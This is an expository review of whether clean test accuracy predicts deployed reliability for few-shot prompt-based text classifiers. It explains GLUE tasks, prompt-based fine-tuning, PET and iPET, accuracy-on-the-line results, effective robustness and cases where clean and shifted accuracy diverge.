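# Does clean accuracy predict reliability? Evidence from few-shot prompt-based text classifiers under adversarial inputs

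## What clean accuracy measures, and how few-shot prompt-based classifiers work

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes. Classifiers are used to separate spam from ordinary mail, sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and find hate speech on social platforms. Most modern classifiers start from a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict missing words. Developers adapt the model to their task with labelled examples, which are texts paired with the right class. They then test the classifier on labelled texts kept out of training and measure the share it gets right. When the test texts are unmodified and come from the same source as the training texts, this share is the classifier's clean accuracy, or in-distribution accuracy.

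People who deploy a classifier care about a different quantity, its deployed reliability, which is how often it is right on the inputs it receives in use. Those inputs may come from a new source, and some may come from people who want the classifier to fail, such as a spammer who rewords a message until it passes the filter. An adversarial example is an input that someone writes or alters so that a model gets it wrong, while people still label it correctly.

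Few-shot classifiers, which learn from a few dozen labelled examples per class, are a good case for testing whether clean accuracy predicts reliability. On some tasks their clean accuracy is close to that of classifiers trained on thousands of labels, and a developer with only a few dozen labels per class has little else to judge a classifier by.

### What a held-out score guarantees

The case for trusting a held-out score is statistical, and Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, spell it out. A test yields the empirical error of a classifier $f$ on a test set $D_e$:

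$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

For accuracy, $\ell$ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so clean accuracy is $1-\hat{R}(f)$. We want to know the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, which is the average over every text that the source could produce. The empirical error estimates this well if the test data played no part in building the classifier, are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and are numerous enough.

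Measured accuracy is less precise when the test set is small. In the few-shot experiments in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (Gao, Fisch and Chen, 2020), one test set has 872 sentences and another has only 277 sentence pairs. By the usual binomial formula, the 95% margin of error is about 1.7 points either way for a score of 93% on the larger set, and about 5.5 points for a score of 69% on the smaller one. Few-shot training adds further variation because a different draw of training examples produces a different classifier, so Gao and colleagues average over five draws.

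This argument applies only to data from the same source as the test data. Freiesleben and Zezulka call applying the result to another source an extrapolation, which needs separate evidence, and their main example shows how easily it can fail. When researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, by copying the original collection procedure, existing models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, although their ranking stayed the same.

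"Clean accuracy predicts later behaviour" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others. The table shows invented accuracies for three classifiers.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | New data: same level | New data: same ranking only | New data: different level that a formula gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 94 | 71 | 81 |
| B | 88 | 88 | 70 | 72 |
| C | 82 | 82 | 45 | 63 |

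In the last column, accuracy on new data is always 1.5 times clean accuracy minus 60, so a fourth classifier with a clean accuracy of 85% should score 67.5% on new data. If only the ranking carries over, we can predict only that it will score somewhere between 45% and 70%. That doesn't help much in deciding whether to deploy it, though the ranking is still a reason to prefer B.

Most people have the same-level reading in mind, but it has the weakest support. For image classifiers, Freiesleben and Zezulka find good evidence that rankings transfer between datasets, but little evidence that absolute scores do. Moritz Hardt's *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) goes further and treats rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) supports the formula reading. It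 reports a strong correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy on shifted data for many image models, though the correlation is weaker for some synthetic shifts. However, someone must first test a group of models on the new data to find the formula.

### Six tests from the GLUE benchmark

The few-shot experiments mostly use tasks from *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of English language-understanding tests assembled from existing datasets. Six evaluations matter most, because each has an adversarial counterpart. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier that always answers with the most common class.

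| Evaluation | Task | Example and correct answer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is a sentence from a film review positive or negative? | "No reason to watch it." Negative | 50.9% |
| QQP | Do two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | "How can I learn to swim?" / "What is the best way to learn swimming?" Duplicate | about 63% |
| MNLI matched | Does the first text imply the second, contradict it, or neither? | A speaker from Saint Louis recalls the Cardinals as mostly a losing team. / "The St. Louis Cardinals have always won." Contradiction | 32.7% |
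| MNLI mismatched | The same, with texts from sources absent from training | "The museum closes at five on Sundays." / "Entry is free on Sundays." Neither | 33.0% |
| RTE | Does the first text imply the second? | Some 3,000 inhabitants of Slovenia declared themselves ethnic Italians. / "Slovenia has 3,000 inhabitants." No | 52.7% |
| QNLI | Does a sentence from Wikipedia contain the answer to a question? | "When did the bridge open?" / "The bridge is 300 metres long." No | 49.5% |

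The Cardinals and Slovenia pairs are shortened from real items in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). The film sentence is an illustration from Gao and colleagues, and the other three are invented.

Accuracy should be read against the guessing column. An accuracy of 60% is far above guessing on MNLI but slightly below it on QQP, where 63% of pairs are not duplicates. For that reason, researchers often report F1 on QQP as well. F1 combines the share of predicted duplicates that are real with the share of real duplicates that the classifier finds, so a classifier that never answers "duplicate" gets zero.

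MNLI mismatched does not fit the definition of clean accuracy well, although few-shot studies report it next to the clean scores. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), which introduced the dataset, draws on ten genres of speech and writing but puts only five of them in the training data. The mismatched examples come from the other five. Those genres were not chosen to cause errors, so the mismatched set is a mild natural distribution shift. The shift barely lowers accuracy for the model that Gao and colleagues used, which gets 89.8% on the matched examples and 89.5% on the mismatched ones when trained on all the labels.

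### From a film review to a label

Take the sentence "No reason to watch it." A prompt-based classifier first puts it into a template, which adds a few words and a gap:

> No reason to watch it. It was ____.

The underlying network is a masked language model such as RoBERTa or ALBERT. Its original training, called pretraining, consisted of filling gaps in ordinary text, so it can already give every word in its vocabulary a score for this one. A verbaliser links words to classes: here "great" stands for positive and "terrible" for negative. The classifier keeps the scores of those two words, ignores the rest, and converts them to probabilities with the softmax function:

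$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(s(v(y) \mid T(x))\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(s(v(y') \mid T(x))\big)}$$

In this formula, $x$ is the review, $T(x)$ is the review inside its template, $v(y)$ is the label word for class $y$, and $s(w \mid T(x))$ is the model's score for word $w$ in the gap. The sum is over the classes.

Suppose, for illustration, that the model scores "terrible" at 3.4 and "great" at 1.2. Then $e^{3.4} \approx 30.0$ and $e^{1.2} \approx 3.3$, so the probability of "negative" is $30.0/33.3 \approx 0.90$. Even if the model scored "boring" above both words, this probability would be the same, because "boring" doesn't represent a class.

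Prompt-based fine-tuning also uses labelled examples, which the steps so far do not need. For each training review, the developer computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. The loss in the example is about 0.11, but it would have been 2.3 if the correct answer had been "positive". An optimiser then adjusts all the network's weights in small steps to reduce the total loss.

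Classic fine-tuning adds a new classification layer instead of using a template and label words. The network converts the review into a list of numbers, 1,024 of them in RoBERTa-large. The new layer multiplies that list by a matrix with one row per class, and a softmax turns the results into probabilities. For two classes, the matrix has 2,048 entries. They all start out random, and with 16 examples per class, there are 32 labelled reviews to train them on.

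Gao and colleagues see the main advantage of prompting in this difference. Prompt-based fine-tuning introduces no new parameters. It reuses the part of the network that already scores "great" and "terrible", and it keeps the task close to the one the network practised in pretraining. Their clean accuracies for RoBERTa-large, in per cent, bear them out:

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched | RTE | QNLI |
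|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone, no training examples | 83.6 | 50.8 | 51.7 | 51.3 | 50.8 |
| Classic fine-tuning, 16 per class | 81.4 | 45.8 | 47.8 | 54.4 | 60.2 |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning, 16 per class | 92.7 | 68.3 | 70.5 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
| The same with demonstrations (LM-BFF) | 92.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 68.7 | 69.2 |
| Classic fine-tuning, all training labels | 95.0 | 89.8 | 89.5 | 80.9 | 93.3 |

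On SST-2, prompting the model without any labeled examples beats classic fine-tuning with 32. The model already had most of the ability before fine-tuning, and the labels only had to improve it. This explanation fits RTE and QNLI less well, because prompting without fine-tuning does about as well as guessing on them, yet prompt-based fine-tuning with 32 examples still beats classic fine-tuning.

Replacing sensible label words with "cat" for positive and "dog" for negative lowers accuracy on SST-2 only from 92.7% to 91.5%. Using "terrible" for positive and "great" for negative lowers it to 83.2%, which is still no worse than classic fine-tuning. Sensible words help, but a good part of the gain probably comes from starting with a trained output layer instead of a random one.

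Findings differ on how much the rest of the wording matters. *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters* (Logan, Balažević and colleagues, 2021) found that fine-tuned models reach competitive accuracy even with a bare gap and no template text. *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts* (Schick and Schütze, 2021) compared 23 templates on each of three other datasets. Bare gaps did worst every time, and templates phrased as a question and answer did best on average.

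Prompting is not always more accurate than classic fine-tuning on clean data either. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, classic fine-tuning with 16 examples per class scored 88.8% on sorting questions by type, compared with 84.8% for the hand-written prompt. Classic fine-tuning also did better at judging whether sentences are grammatical. They suggest this is because ungrammatical sentences are unlike the text the model learned from.

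Prompting's advantage over classic fine-tuning shrinks with more labeled examples. On SNLI, another inference dataset, Gao and colleagues saw the two few-shot methods converge at around 256 examples per class. In *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding*, Nookala, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) tested a different model, ALBERT-xxlarge, with 64 examples per class. Average clean accuracy over the six GLUE evaluations was 66.2% for classic fine-tuning and 81.4% for prompting with demonstrations, compared with 91.7% for full training.

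### Demonstrations, several prompts, and unlabelled text

Three elaborations of prompt-based fine-tuning recur in the adversarial experiments, and they differ in what they add to the single prompt.

LM-BFF, the method of Gao and colleagues, adds solved examples. (The letters stand for "better few-shot fine-tuning of language models".) Behind the review and its gap, the input carries one training example per class with the gap already filled:

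> No reason to watch it. It was ____. A warm and funny film. It was great. Two hours of my life gone. It was terrible.

The developer picks these demonstrations at random from the half of each class's training examples that most resemble the new input. At test time, LM-BFF repeats the prediction with 16 different sets of demonstrations and averages the log-probabilities. In the table above, the demonstrations add nearly five points on QNLI and nothing on SST-2. The full method also searches for templates automatically, but Nookala and colleagues left this step out so that all their methods could use hand-written prompts.

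In-context learning also puts solved examples in the input, but it leaves the language model's weights fixed, so only the instructions and examples in the input adapt the model to the task. RoBERTa-large is too small to do this well. With 32 examples in its input, it scored 84.8% on SST-2, barely higher than with the prompt alone.

Pattern-exploiting training, or PET, adds more prompts. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, designed it for developers who cannot tell in advance which template will work. They fine-tune a separate copy of the language model for each pairing of template and verbaliser, then take a weighted average of the copies' scores:

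$$s(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p} w(p)\, s_p(y \mid x)$$

Here $s_p$ is the score from the copy with prompt $p$, $w(p)$ is its weight, and $Z$ is the sum of the weights. Either all the weights are equal, or each is its prompt's accuracy on the training examples before fine-tuning.

For SST-2, Nookala and colleagues used four templates, including "All in all, it was ____" after the review and "Just ____!" before it, with "bad" and "good" as label words. Suppose that for one review the four copies score "bad" above "good" by 2.2, 1.5, −0.3 and 1.8 (again invented, with equal weights). On its own, the third copy would classify the review as positive. The average margin is 1.3, which the softmax converts to a probability of 0.79 for "negative".

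In the original 2020 version of PET, the combined copies then assign label probabilities to a large set of unlabelled text, and a new classifier with an ordinary classification layer learns from the result. Nookala and colleagues omitted this stage. Their version only combines four models and uses no unlabelled text, so its results are not interchangeable with those of the 2020 method.

Iterative PET, or iPET, adds rounds of self-labelling. After a first round of PET, each copy of the model gets a larger training set, whose additional labels come from a random selection of the other copies. The procedure favours texts on which those copies are confident, assuming that confident labels are more often right. New models then train on the larger sets, and the cycle repeats. In the original version, the training sets grow fivefold each time until they hold at least 1,000 examples, so a set of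 ten human-labelled examples grows to 50, 250 and finally 1,250.

With 100 human labels, accuracy on matched MNLI was 47.9% for classic fine-tuning, 74.7% for PET and 78.4% for iPET. With 1,000 labels, PET was 12 points more accurate than classic fine-tuning on MNLI and less than two points more accurate on restaurant ratings, but no more accurate on news topics.

Nookala and colleagues ran a smaller version of iPET, with three generations, 500 unlabelled texts and a growth factor of three. They trained models on two random samples of 64 examples per class, and the model from each sample labelled texts for the other. iPET therefore draws on up to 128 human labels per class, while the methods it is compared with have 64, and this advantage may contribute to any lead it shows.

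### When a classifier counts as few-shot

A developer who fine-tunes a model must also choose a template, label words, a learning rate and when to stop training. Developers usually try several settings and keep the one that does best on a development set, a further batch of labelled examples. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) objected that many reported few-shot results relied on large development sets, whose labels the developer could have used for training. A classifier with 32 training examples and 320 development examples has used 352 labels, so the fair comparison is with a classifier trained on 352. They use "true few-shot learning" only for cases in which the few training examples are the only labels in the whole process.

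Scores depend partly on how many labelled examples are used to choose prompts and settings. Perez and colleagues gave language models five solved examples of a fact-recall task and used only those five to choose among about a dozen prompts per type of fact. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt, which a large held-out set would have identified. Gao and colleagues kept their development sets as small as their training sets, so "16 per class" in their tables means 32 labels per class. When they made the development set ten times larger and kept the same training examples, prompt-based fine-tuning gained 0.3 points on SST-2 and 2.5 on SNLI.

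Combining prompts is one way to avoid having to find the best one, as Schick and Schütze argued in their 2021 reply to Perez and colleagues. With 10 or 100 labels and no development set, PET beat even the best of its 23 individual templates, and combining four templates worked nearly as well as combining all 23. But PET also used 1,000 unlabelled texts, and even with one template it did much better than the average single-template model. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the unlabelled text, which the version of PET in Nookala and colleagues' study doesn't use.

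For the adversarial comparison, Nookala and colleagues followed the true few-shot argument and did no extensive tuning. They took most of their settings from Gao and colleagues, who had picked the candidate values in pilot experiments on SST-2 and SNLI. The settings therefore reflect a little outside knowledge of SST-2, and the clean score on SST-2 may slightly overstate what a developer would get on a new task with only 64 labels per class.

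## When accuracy on naturally shifted data follows clean accuracy

The strongest case for trusting clean accuracy comes from natural distribution shifts, where the data come from a new source but nobody chose them to cause errors. On many of these shifts, clean accuracy predicts a classifier's accuracy on the new data to within a point or two, even when the two accuracies differ by ten points. Most of the evidence concerns images rather than language, and models that learn from a prompt and a few examples are among the exceptions to this pattern.

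### One dot per model

To study this relationship, Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models. For each pair of datasets, they trained many models on the first dataset and tested each model on held-out data from the first and on data from the second. They then plotted each model as a dot, with clean accuracy on the horizontal axis and out-of-distribution accuracy on the vertical axis.

Older theory gives little reason to expect any order in such a plot. It limits the gap between the two accuracies by a distance $d$ between the original distribution $D$ and the new one $D'$:

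$$|\mathrm{acc}_D(f) - \mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D, D')$$

If the distributions are far apart, this permits almost any combination of accuracies. But on many pairs of datasets, the dots fell very close to a line. The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear relationship with the other accounts for. It was 0.995 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested on CIFAR-10.1, a re-creation of its test set. It was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, a re-creation of the ImageNet test set. The pattern also held on data that wasn't a re-creation. For 162 models that classify satellite images, tested on pictures from later years and scored on their worst region, $R^2$ was 0.984.

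Neural networks and much older methods such as logistic regression fell on the same lines. Training for longer, changing the settings or using anywhere from 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training data moved a model along the line but not off it. This suggests that having few labels lowers a classifier's accuracy on new data only as much as its lower clean accuracy would predict. That may not hold for few-shot text classifiers, because even 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 pictures and few-shot text classifiers get most of their ability from pretraining.

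The lines are straight only after the accuracies are rescaled. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a trend plotted in percentage points would have to bend near the top. Miller and colleagues therefore used the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so going from 84% to 98% counts as about the same improvement as going from 50% to 84%.

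With a fitted line, we can predict shifted accuracy by hand. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, report a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216 for CIFAR-10.1. For a classifier with a clean accuracy of 95%:

$$\Phi^{-1}(0.95) = 1.645, \qquad 0.842 \times 1.645 - 0.216 = 1.169, \qquad \Phi(1.169) = 0.879$$

A model with 95% clean accuracy should therefore score about 88% on the new pictures. By the same calculation, a model with 90% clean accuracy should score about 81%, so a five-point difference in clean accuracy corresponds to a difference of about seven points on the new pictures.

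Clean accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy on shifted data in Camelyon17, a set of breast-tissue images. The task is to detect tumour tissue, and the shifted test images come from a hospital absent from the training data, with its own staining and imaging procedures. Among models with 95% clean accuracy, Miller and colleagues found that accuracy on the new hospital's images ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The spread remained when they averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs.

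One possible cause is a clean test set so similar to the training set that it may be too easy to distinguish good models from bad ones. In an early version of iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, pictures from the same burst could appear in both the training set and the clean test set. Fine-tuned models had similarly high clean scores, but their scores on new cameras varied widely. The relationship between the two scores was much clearer in a later version, which separated the training and clean test sets by date.

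### Why a random shift gives a line

Miller and colleagues also offer a small mathematical model in which the line can be proved. There are two equally common classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers that follows a normal distribution around a class centre:

$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu y,\ \sigma^2 I)$$

The shift changes the centre and the spread:

$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma$$

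Here $\alpha$ rescales the useful signal, $\gamma$ rescales the noise, and $\beta$ sets the size of a push in a random direction $\Delta$ of length 1. The classifier is linear, so it answers with the sign of $\theta^\top x$ for some list of weights $\theta$. Their Theorem 1 holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $\Delta$:

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(\theta)) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D}(\theta))\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

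On the probit scale, then, shifted accuracy is clean accuracy times $\alpha/\gamma$, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $d^{-1/2}$.

The proof is short. The classifier is right when $y\,\theta^\top x$ is positive. That quantity follows a normal distribution with mean $\theta^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\|\theta\|\sigma$, so clean accuracy is $\Phi(\theta^\top\mu / \|\theta\|\sigma)$, and its probit is simply a ratio of signal to noise. Putting in the shifted centre and spread gives

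$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(\theta)) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D}(\theta)) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

The first term is the line. The second depends on how far the random push points along the classifier's weights. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. The probability that the last fraction exceeds $z$ in absolute value is at most $2e^{-dz^2/2}$, and setting this equal to $\delta$ gives the bound.

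In their simulation, Miller and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.7$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$. A clean accuracy of 95% has a probit of 1.645, which predicts a shifted probit of $0.7 \times 1.645 = 1.151$, or a shifted accuracy of 87.5%. With $\sigma = 1$ and 100 dimensions, the theorem bounds the true shifted accuracy between 84.5% and 90.1% at 95% confidence. With the simulation's 100,000 dimensions, the margin is about 0.1 percentage points.

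This argument assumes that the direction of the shift is independent of the classifier. An adversary who knows $\theta$ can choose $\Delta$ to oppose it, and the second term is then no longer small. Pretraining can also break the independence, but in the classifier's favor. If the pretraining data contained something like the new source, the classifier may already be adapted to the shift and score above the line.

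The theorem also requires noise of the same size in every direction, or at least a shift that scales all the noise equally. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the CIFAR-10 test set. $R^2$ was only 0.44 with noise of equal size in every direction, but 0.93 with noise that had the same covariance as the images. This is fairly good support for the explanation. But the theorem's line has no intercept, and the lines fitted to real datasets do, so the explanation is incomplete even for photographs.

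### Effective robustness

If most models lie on a line, the natural question about a new training method is whether it puts a model above the line. Effective robustness is the vertical distance:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f) - \ell(\mathrm{acc}_D(f))$$

Here $\ell$ gives the shifted accuracy expected of a reference model with a given clean accuracy. On the CIFAR-10.1 line, the expected accuracy on the new images is 88% for a classifier that scores 95% on clean data. If the classifier scores 90% on the new images, its effective robustness is about two percentage points.

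Positive effective robustness does not always mean a better classifier. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a good model with random guessing can produce a classifier above the line. Suppose a classifier on the line, with 95% clean and 87.9% shifted accuracy, answers at random half the time. With ten classes, its accuracies fall to 52.5% and 48.9%. The line predicts 43.5% shifted accuracy for a clean accuracy of 52.5%, so the classifier has gained more than five points of effective robustness despite becoming much less accurate on both clean and shifted data. We should therefore be careful with models that have high effective robustness and low clean accuracy, which is common among few-shot models.

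Pretrained image models don't always follow the usual line. When Miller and colleagues fine-tuned models pretrained on ImageNet, they stayed on the line for CIFAR-10.2 (another re-creation of CIFAR-10) and for satellite images, but formed a different line for wildlife photographs. ImageNet models used on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning lay above the usual line, closer to equal accuracy on both test sets. A plausible reason is that training on a dataset also teaches a model that dataset's quirks, which help on the clean test but not elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a text classifier that has seen only a few dozen labelled examples should have picked up fewer quirks and lie above the line too.

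### Question answering with many examples and with few

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, using more than 350 language models and 16 datasets. The reference dataset was SQuAD, in which a model answers a question by finding the right words in a Wikipedia passage. The other 15 draw on sources such as newspaper articles, Amazon reviews, Reddit posts, medical papers and school science books. They scored the models by F1, which here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

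Models trained on all of SQuAD followed a single trend. Neither architecture nor parameter count clearly affected effective robustness, and two training methods designed to improve robustness did not move models off this trend.

How the model was adapted to the task did matter. Models lay above the trend for fully trained models if they used a prompt alone, in-context learning, or prompt-based fine-tuning on a few examples. Few-shot models stayed close to that trend if they used a newly added layer to mark where the answer starts and ends. So having few labels is not enough by itself, and the advantage appeared when the model also kept the output format from its pretraining, as prompt-based text classifiers do.

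The number of labeled examples still affects robustness. When Awadalla and colleagues increased the training examples for prompted GPT models from 16 to 1,024, the models improved on SQuAD but their effective robustness fell. This fits the idea that models learn dataset quirks as they train.

The few-shot models are still no more accurate on new data. The fully trained model with the best SQuAD score beat the best in-context model by more than ten points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. A developer who picked the fully trained model for its clean score would have lost no accuracy on average, but would have been wrong to expect its lead on SQuAD to carry over.

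The averages also combine datasets with different results. On new Wikipedia passages, all the models scored nearly as well as on SQuAD, which left little room for a more robust model to do better. On SearchQA, which uses quiz-show questions, most models that worked from a prompt alone or from examples in the input had no advantage. Awadalla and colleagues used only one reference dataset. Two of their most robust few-shot models were also larger than all the other few-shot models, so size may explain part of the result.

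### Text classification with many examples and with few

*Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest evidence for text classification. The researchers used 14 datasets for natural language inference, sentiment and question answering to test whether models that need fewer labels to reach a given clean accuracy also do better on shifted data when clean accuracy is equal. Two models rarely have the same clean accuracy, so the researchers trained each kind of model on samples of increasing size and interpolated between the results.

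In a comparison of prompt-based and classic fine-tuning of BERT-base on inference and sentiment tasks, prompting raised average effective robustness only when training data were scarce. The advantage shrank steadily as the training set grew, and was essentially gone by about 1,000 examples for inference and 130 for sentiment.

These thresholds are close to the training set sizes in the adversarial experiments. Nookala and colleagues used 64 examples per class, which comes to 128 on SST-2 and 192 on MNLI. If the thresholds held for their much larger ALBERT model, which nobody has shown, prompting should lose almost all of its advantage under natural shifts on SST-2 but keep a good part of it on MNLI.

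Even with little training data, prompting improved effective robustness on average but not on every test set. When Liu and colleagues trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI, prompting improved clean accuracy but not effective robustness. Prompting without training examples was no more robust than prompt-based fine-tuning, and sometimes less so. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that exposure to the training data reduces robustness, and it differs from what Awadalla and colleagues found for question answering. Liu and colleagues did not test in-context learning.

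Other ways of learning from fewer labels gave equally mixed results. Larger models were more robust on average in sentiment analysis, but not in inference or question answering. But larger models trained on the single sentences of SST-2 and tested on long IMDb film reviews were less robust, because greater size raised their clean accuracy but not their accuracy on the long reviews.

Other papers sometimes state these findings too broadly. Awadalla and colleagues say that Liu and colleagues found no additional robustness in few-shot fine-tuned models, which leaves out the average gain from prompting. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain in question answering to few-shot fine-tuning in general, although only the prompted models had it.

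### One shifted test does not stand in for another

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* whether testing on a single new dataset is enough to judge how well a model generalises. They applied prompt-based fine-tuning to two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, using 32 to 128 examples from MNLI or SNLI, and then tested the models on seven other inference datasets. All the tasks had two classes, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows accuracies, averaged over three runs, for two of the largest models after training on 128 examples from SNLI.

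| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (clean) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

The clean accuracies differ by two points. On SciTail, a set of school science questions, OPT is 16 points better, and on PAWS it is 20 points worse and no better than guessing. Not all of these datasets are natural shifts, since HANS and ANLI were designed to expose weaknesses in models, but SciTail alone reverses the clean ranking.

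Boglioni and colleagues then tested whether a model that does better than expected on one shifted dataset also does better than expected on another. They measured accuracy at many points during training and fitted a curve that predicts accuracy on each shifted dataset from clean accuracy. For each pair of shifted datasets, they then correlated the differences between actual and predicted accuracy. Some correlations were positive and others negative, although they should be mostly positive if robustness were a single property of a model. The same pair of datasets could give a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not become stronger with larger models.

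This limits what we can conclude from effective robustness on one dataset. It also makes the two earlier studies' averages over many datasets harder to use, because a deployed classifier receives its own mixture of inputs rather than an average of test sets.

### When better clean scores go with worse shifted scores

Clean accuracy can be worse than uninformative about shifted accuracy, because relying on the same clue can raise one and lower the other. Suppose the training data contain mostly complaints about one airline, and the new data contain mostly praise for it. A classifier that relies on the airline's name will gain clean accuracy and lose shifted accuracy. A clue that works in one source but misleads in another is called a spurious correlation.

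Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for such reversals in Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in their pretraining random seed and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, more training raised clean accuracy slightly but lowered accuracy at the new hospital. The pattern was clearer with a training method that pushes models to rely on different features from one another. They also found inverse patterns to some extent in four of five other datasets.

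Teney and colleagues have a good explanation for why earlier studies missed this trade-off between clean and shifted accuracy. When they plotted only the models trained for ten passes, with all ten networks together, the downward trend disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar clean accuracy and varying shifted accuracy. The conclusion therefore depends on which models from the experiment are included. But ordinary training produced only a narrow range of clean accuracies on Camelyon17, so the trade-off is easy to see mostly because they deliberately trained unusual models.

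Some of their evidence comes from language tasks. In the results of an earlier study, they noticed an inverse pattern on three inference benchmarks with severe shifts, while question-answering data with milder shifts from the same researchers showed a positive one. They suggest that, in general, a mild shift gives a rising line and a severe one can give no trend or a falling line. This rule is sensible but hard to apply in advance, because developers often learn how severe a shift is only from the drop in accuracy.

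Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the relationship between clean and shifted accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a misleading clue to the class. With correct labels, clean and shifted accuracy rose together. When they corrupted the labels with probability 0.5 and trained the networks until they had memorised every wrong label, networks with higher clean accuracy did worse on shifted data. When training stopped before that point, the relationship was still positive but weaker.

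To memorise a wrongly labelled picture, a network has to use details that have nothing to do with the class. These do little harm on clean data, where they vary at random, but a shift can move many of them in the same direction at once. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. In the simplest case, the classifier gives a weight of 1 to each of $k$ irrelevant features, and the shift lowers each feature by $g$ on average, with a spread of $s$. If no input scores more than $C$ before the shift, and $C \le gk$, then the chance that a positively classified input changes sides is at least

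$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{k\,(g - C/k)^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

With $g = 0.5$, $s = 1$ and $C = 10$, this is about 12% for 25 irrelevant features and more than 99.9% for 100. More training data does not solve the problem, because a larger dataset with the same share of wrong labels contains more wrong labels to memorise. In a simulation with noisy labels, Sanyal and colleagues found that extra data raised accuracy on clean data but lowered it on shifted data.

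The experiments used images and synthetic data, so we can only guess how the results apply to few-shot text classifiers. A large language model can easily memorise a hundred labelled sentences, and methods such as iPET add other models' labels, some of which are wrong. But half the labels being wrong is a lot of noise, and fine-tuning on a few dozen carefully checked examples may be far from the conditions in which the relationship reverses.

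### Are benchmarks that show the line bad tests?

Researchers use many shifted datasets to test whether models rely on spurious correlations, but Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, conclude that most of the leading ones are poor tests of this. A dataset can reveal such reliance only if the spurious correlation hurts accuracy on the shifted data. They derive conditions under which it does, and show that under these conditions clean and shifted accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation, yet most of the leading datasets show one. A later version of the paper lists the few datasets that meet the conditions and recommends looking for natural upheavals, such as a pandemic, to build more.

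Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that was trained to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays but learned to detect the chest tube that doctors insert after making the diagnosis. The model works well on X-rays similar to its training data. It fails on patients who have a collapsed lung but no tube yet, for whom detection matters most.

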